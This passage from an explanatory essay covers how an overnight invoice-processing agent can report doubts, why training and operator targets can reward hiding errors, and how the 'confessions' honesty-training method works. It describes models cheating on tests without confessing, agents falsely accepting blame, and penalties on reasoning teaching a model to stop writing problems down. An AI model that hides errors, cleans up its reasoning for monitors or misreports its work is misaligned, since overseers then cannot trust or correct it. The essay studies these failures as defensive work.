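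Often the operator won't have left a standing instruction, so the agent can apply the surgeon's principle and ask at the start, while people are still at work. At 20:00 it could send one question: "If I come to doubt some totals overnight and can't reach you, should I hold them or let them be paid?" The question is worth asking because the answer could change what happens to hundreds of payments, and nobody will be available to give it later.

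If the agent gets no answer to that either, it has to choose. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The new Model Spec also warns models not to treat a prediction of what a user would decide as the user's actual decision. The agent should therefore pick the option that is easiest to reverse and label it as its own assumption. For example, it should report "Nobody replied, so I have held these" rather than "held as agreed", which would be inaccurate.

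### Making it safe to admit a mistake

These arrangements depend on the agent reporting its doubts, and both training and an operator's targets can discourage that. Suppose an agent loses a point for every error that it admits or a reviewer finds. If reviewers find one hidden error in five, the agent loses one point for each error it admits and a fifth of a point, on average, for each error it hides. Training on that score would favour hiding errors, even if the agent never reasoned about it. Admission would be the better policy only if the penalty for an admitted error were less than a fifth of the penalty for a hidden error that a reviewer finds.

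A company could cause the same problem by penalising the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If it retrains an agent to avoid runs whose reasoning contains lines like "total disagrees with bank", the agent may learn to make fewer errors, or it may only learn to stop writing them down. The reasoning would contain fewer such lines either way, so the company would have to compare the totals with the bank's records to tell which had happened.

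Researchers at OpenAI have tried to separate the reward for admitting a problem from the reward for the work. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to give a second answer after its main one, called a confession. It works as follows:

1. The model does the task and gives its main answer, which earns a reward in the usual way.
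2. The model then receives a request to report how far it complied with the letter and the spirit of its instructions.
3. Training rewards that report only for its honesty.
4. Nothing in the report changes the reward for the main answer.

A model that cheated on a test therefore loses nothing by admitting it, and gains on the second reward. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the rate of failing to confess after misbehaving is higher. The training improved honesty only modestly, because the model often confessed when asked even before it.

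The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. Joglekar and colleagues found some support for this, mainly for blatant misbehaviour, where a grader could presumably catch a lie more easily. A confession also covers only what the model knows at the time. At midnight the invoice agent would honestly have reported no problems, so it would need to be asked again after each batch about everything it had reported so far. Newer models still leave things out, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did.

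Rewarding every confession would probably also encourage false ones. The agents in CAVE-Bench already accepted blame for faults they hadn't caused. Joglekar and colleagues avoid this problem in principle by rewarding accuracy, so a false confession should score badly too.

Operators can create the same pressures without any training. A manager who counts every unnecessary hold as a mistake is judging by hindsight. Given the costs in the example, a hold after one mismatch is the right choice, even though it turns out to be unnecessary on most nights. If the manager then tells the agent to "avoid unnecessary holds", it may start paying doubtful invoices. It is fairer to check whether the agent's probabilities were roughly right over many nights and whether it followed the agreed default.

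### When several agents share the work

Companies often split a job like the invoice run among several agents. One might load the exchange rates, another convert the totals and a third write the payment file. The agent that notices the mismatch may not have caused it, and each agent can assume that another will send the warning.

Naming one agent should help for the same reason that naming one person in the accounts office does. The operator can make one agent responsible for late findings, give it the call list and the power to hold payments, and instruct the others to send it every mismatch, even those they think they can explain. The agent that loaded the table shouldn't have this role, because it would be judging its own work. Every agent also needs the phone number, in case the responsible one has crashed.
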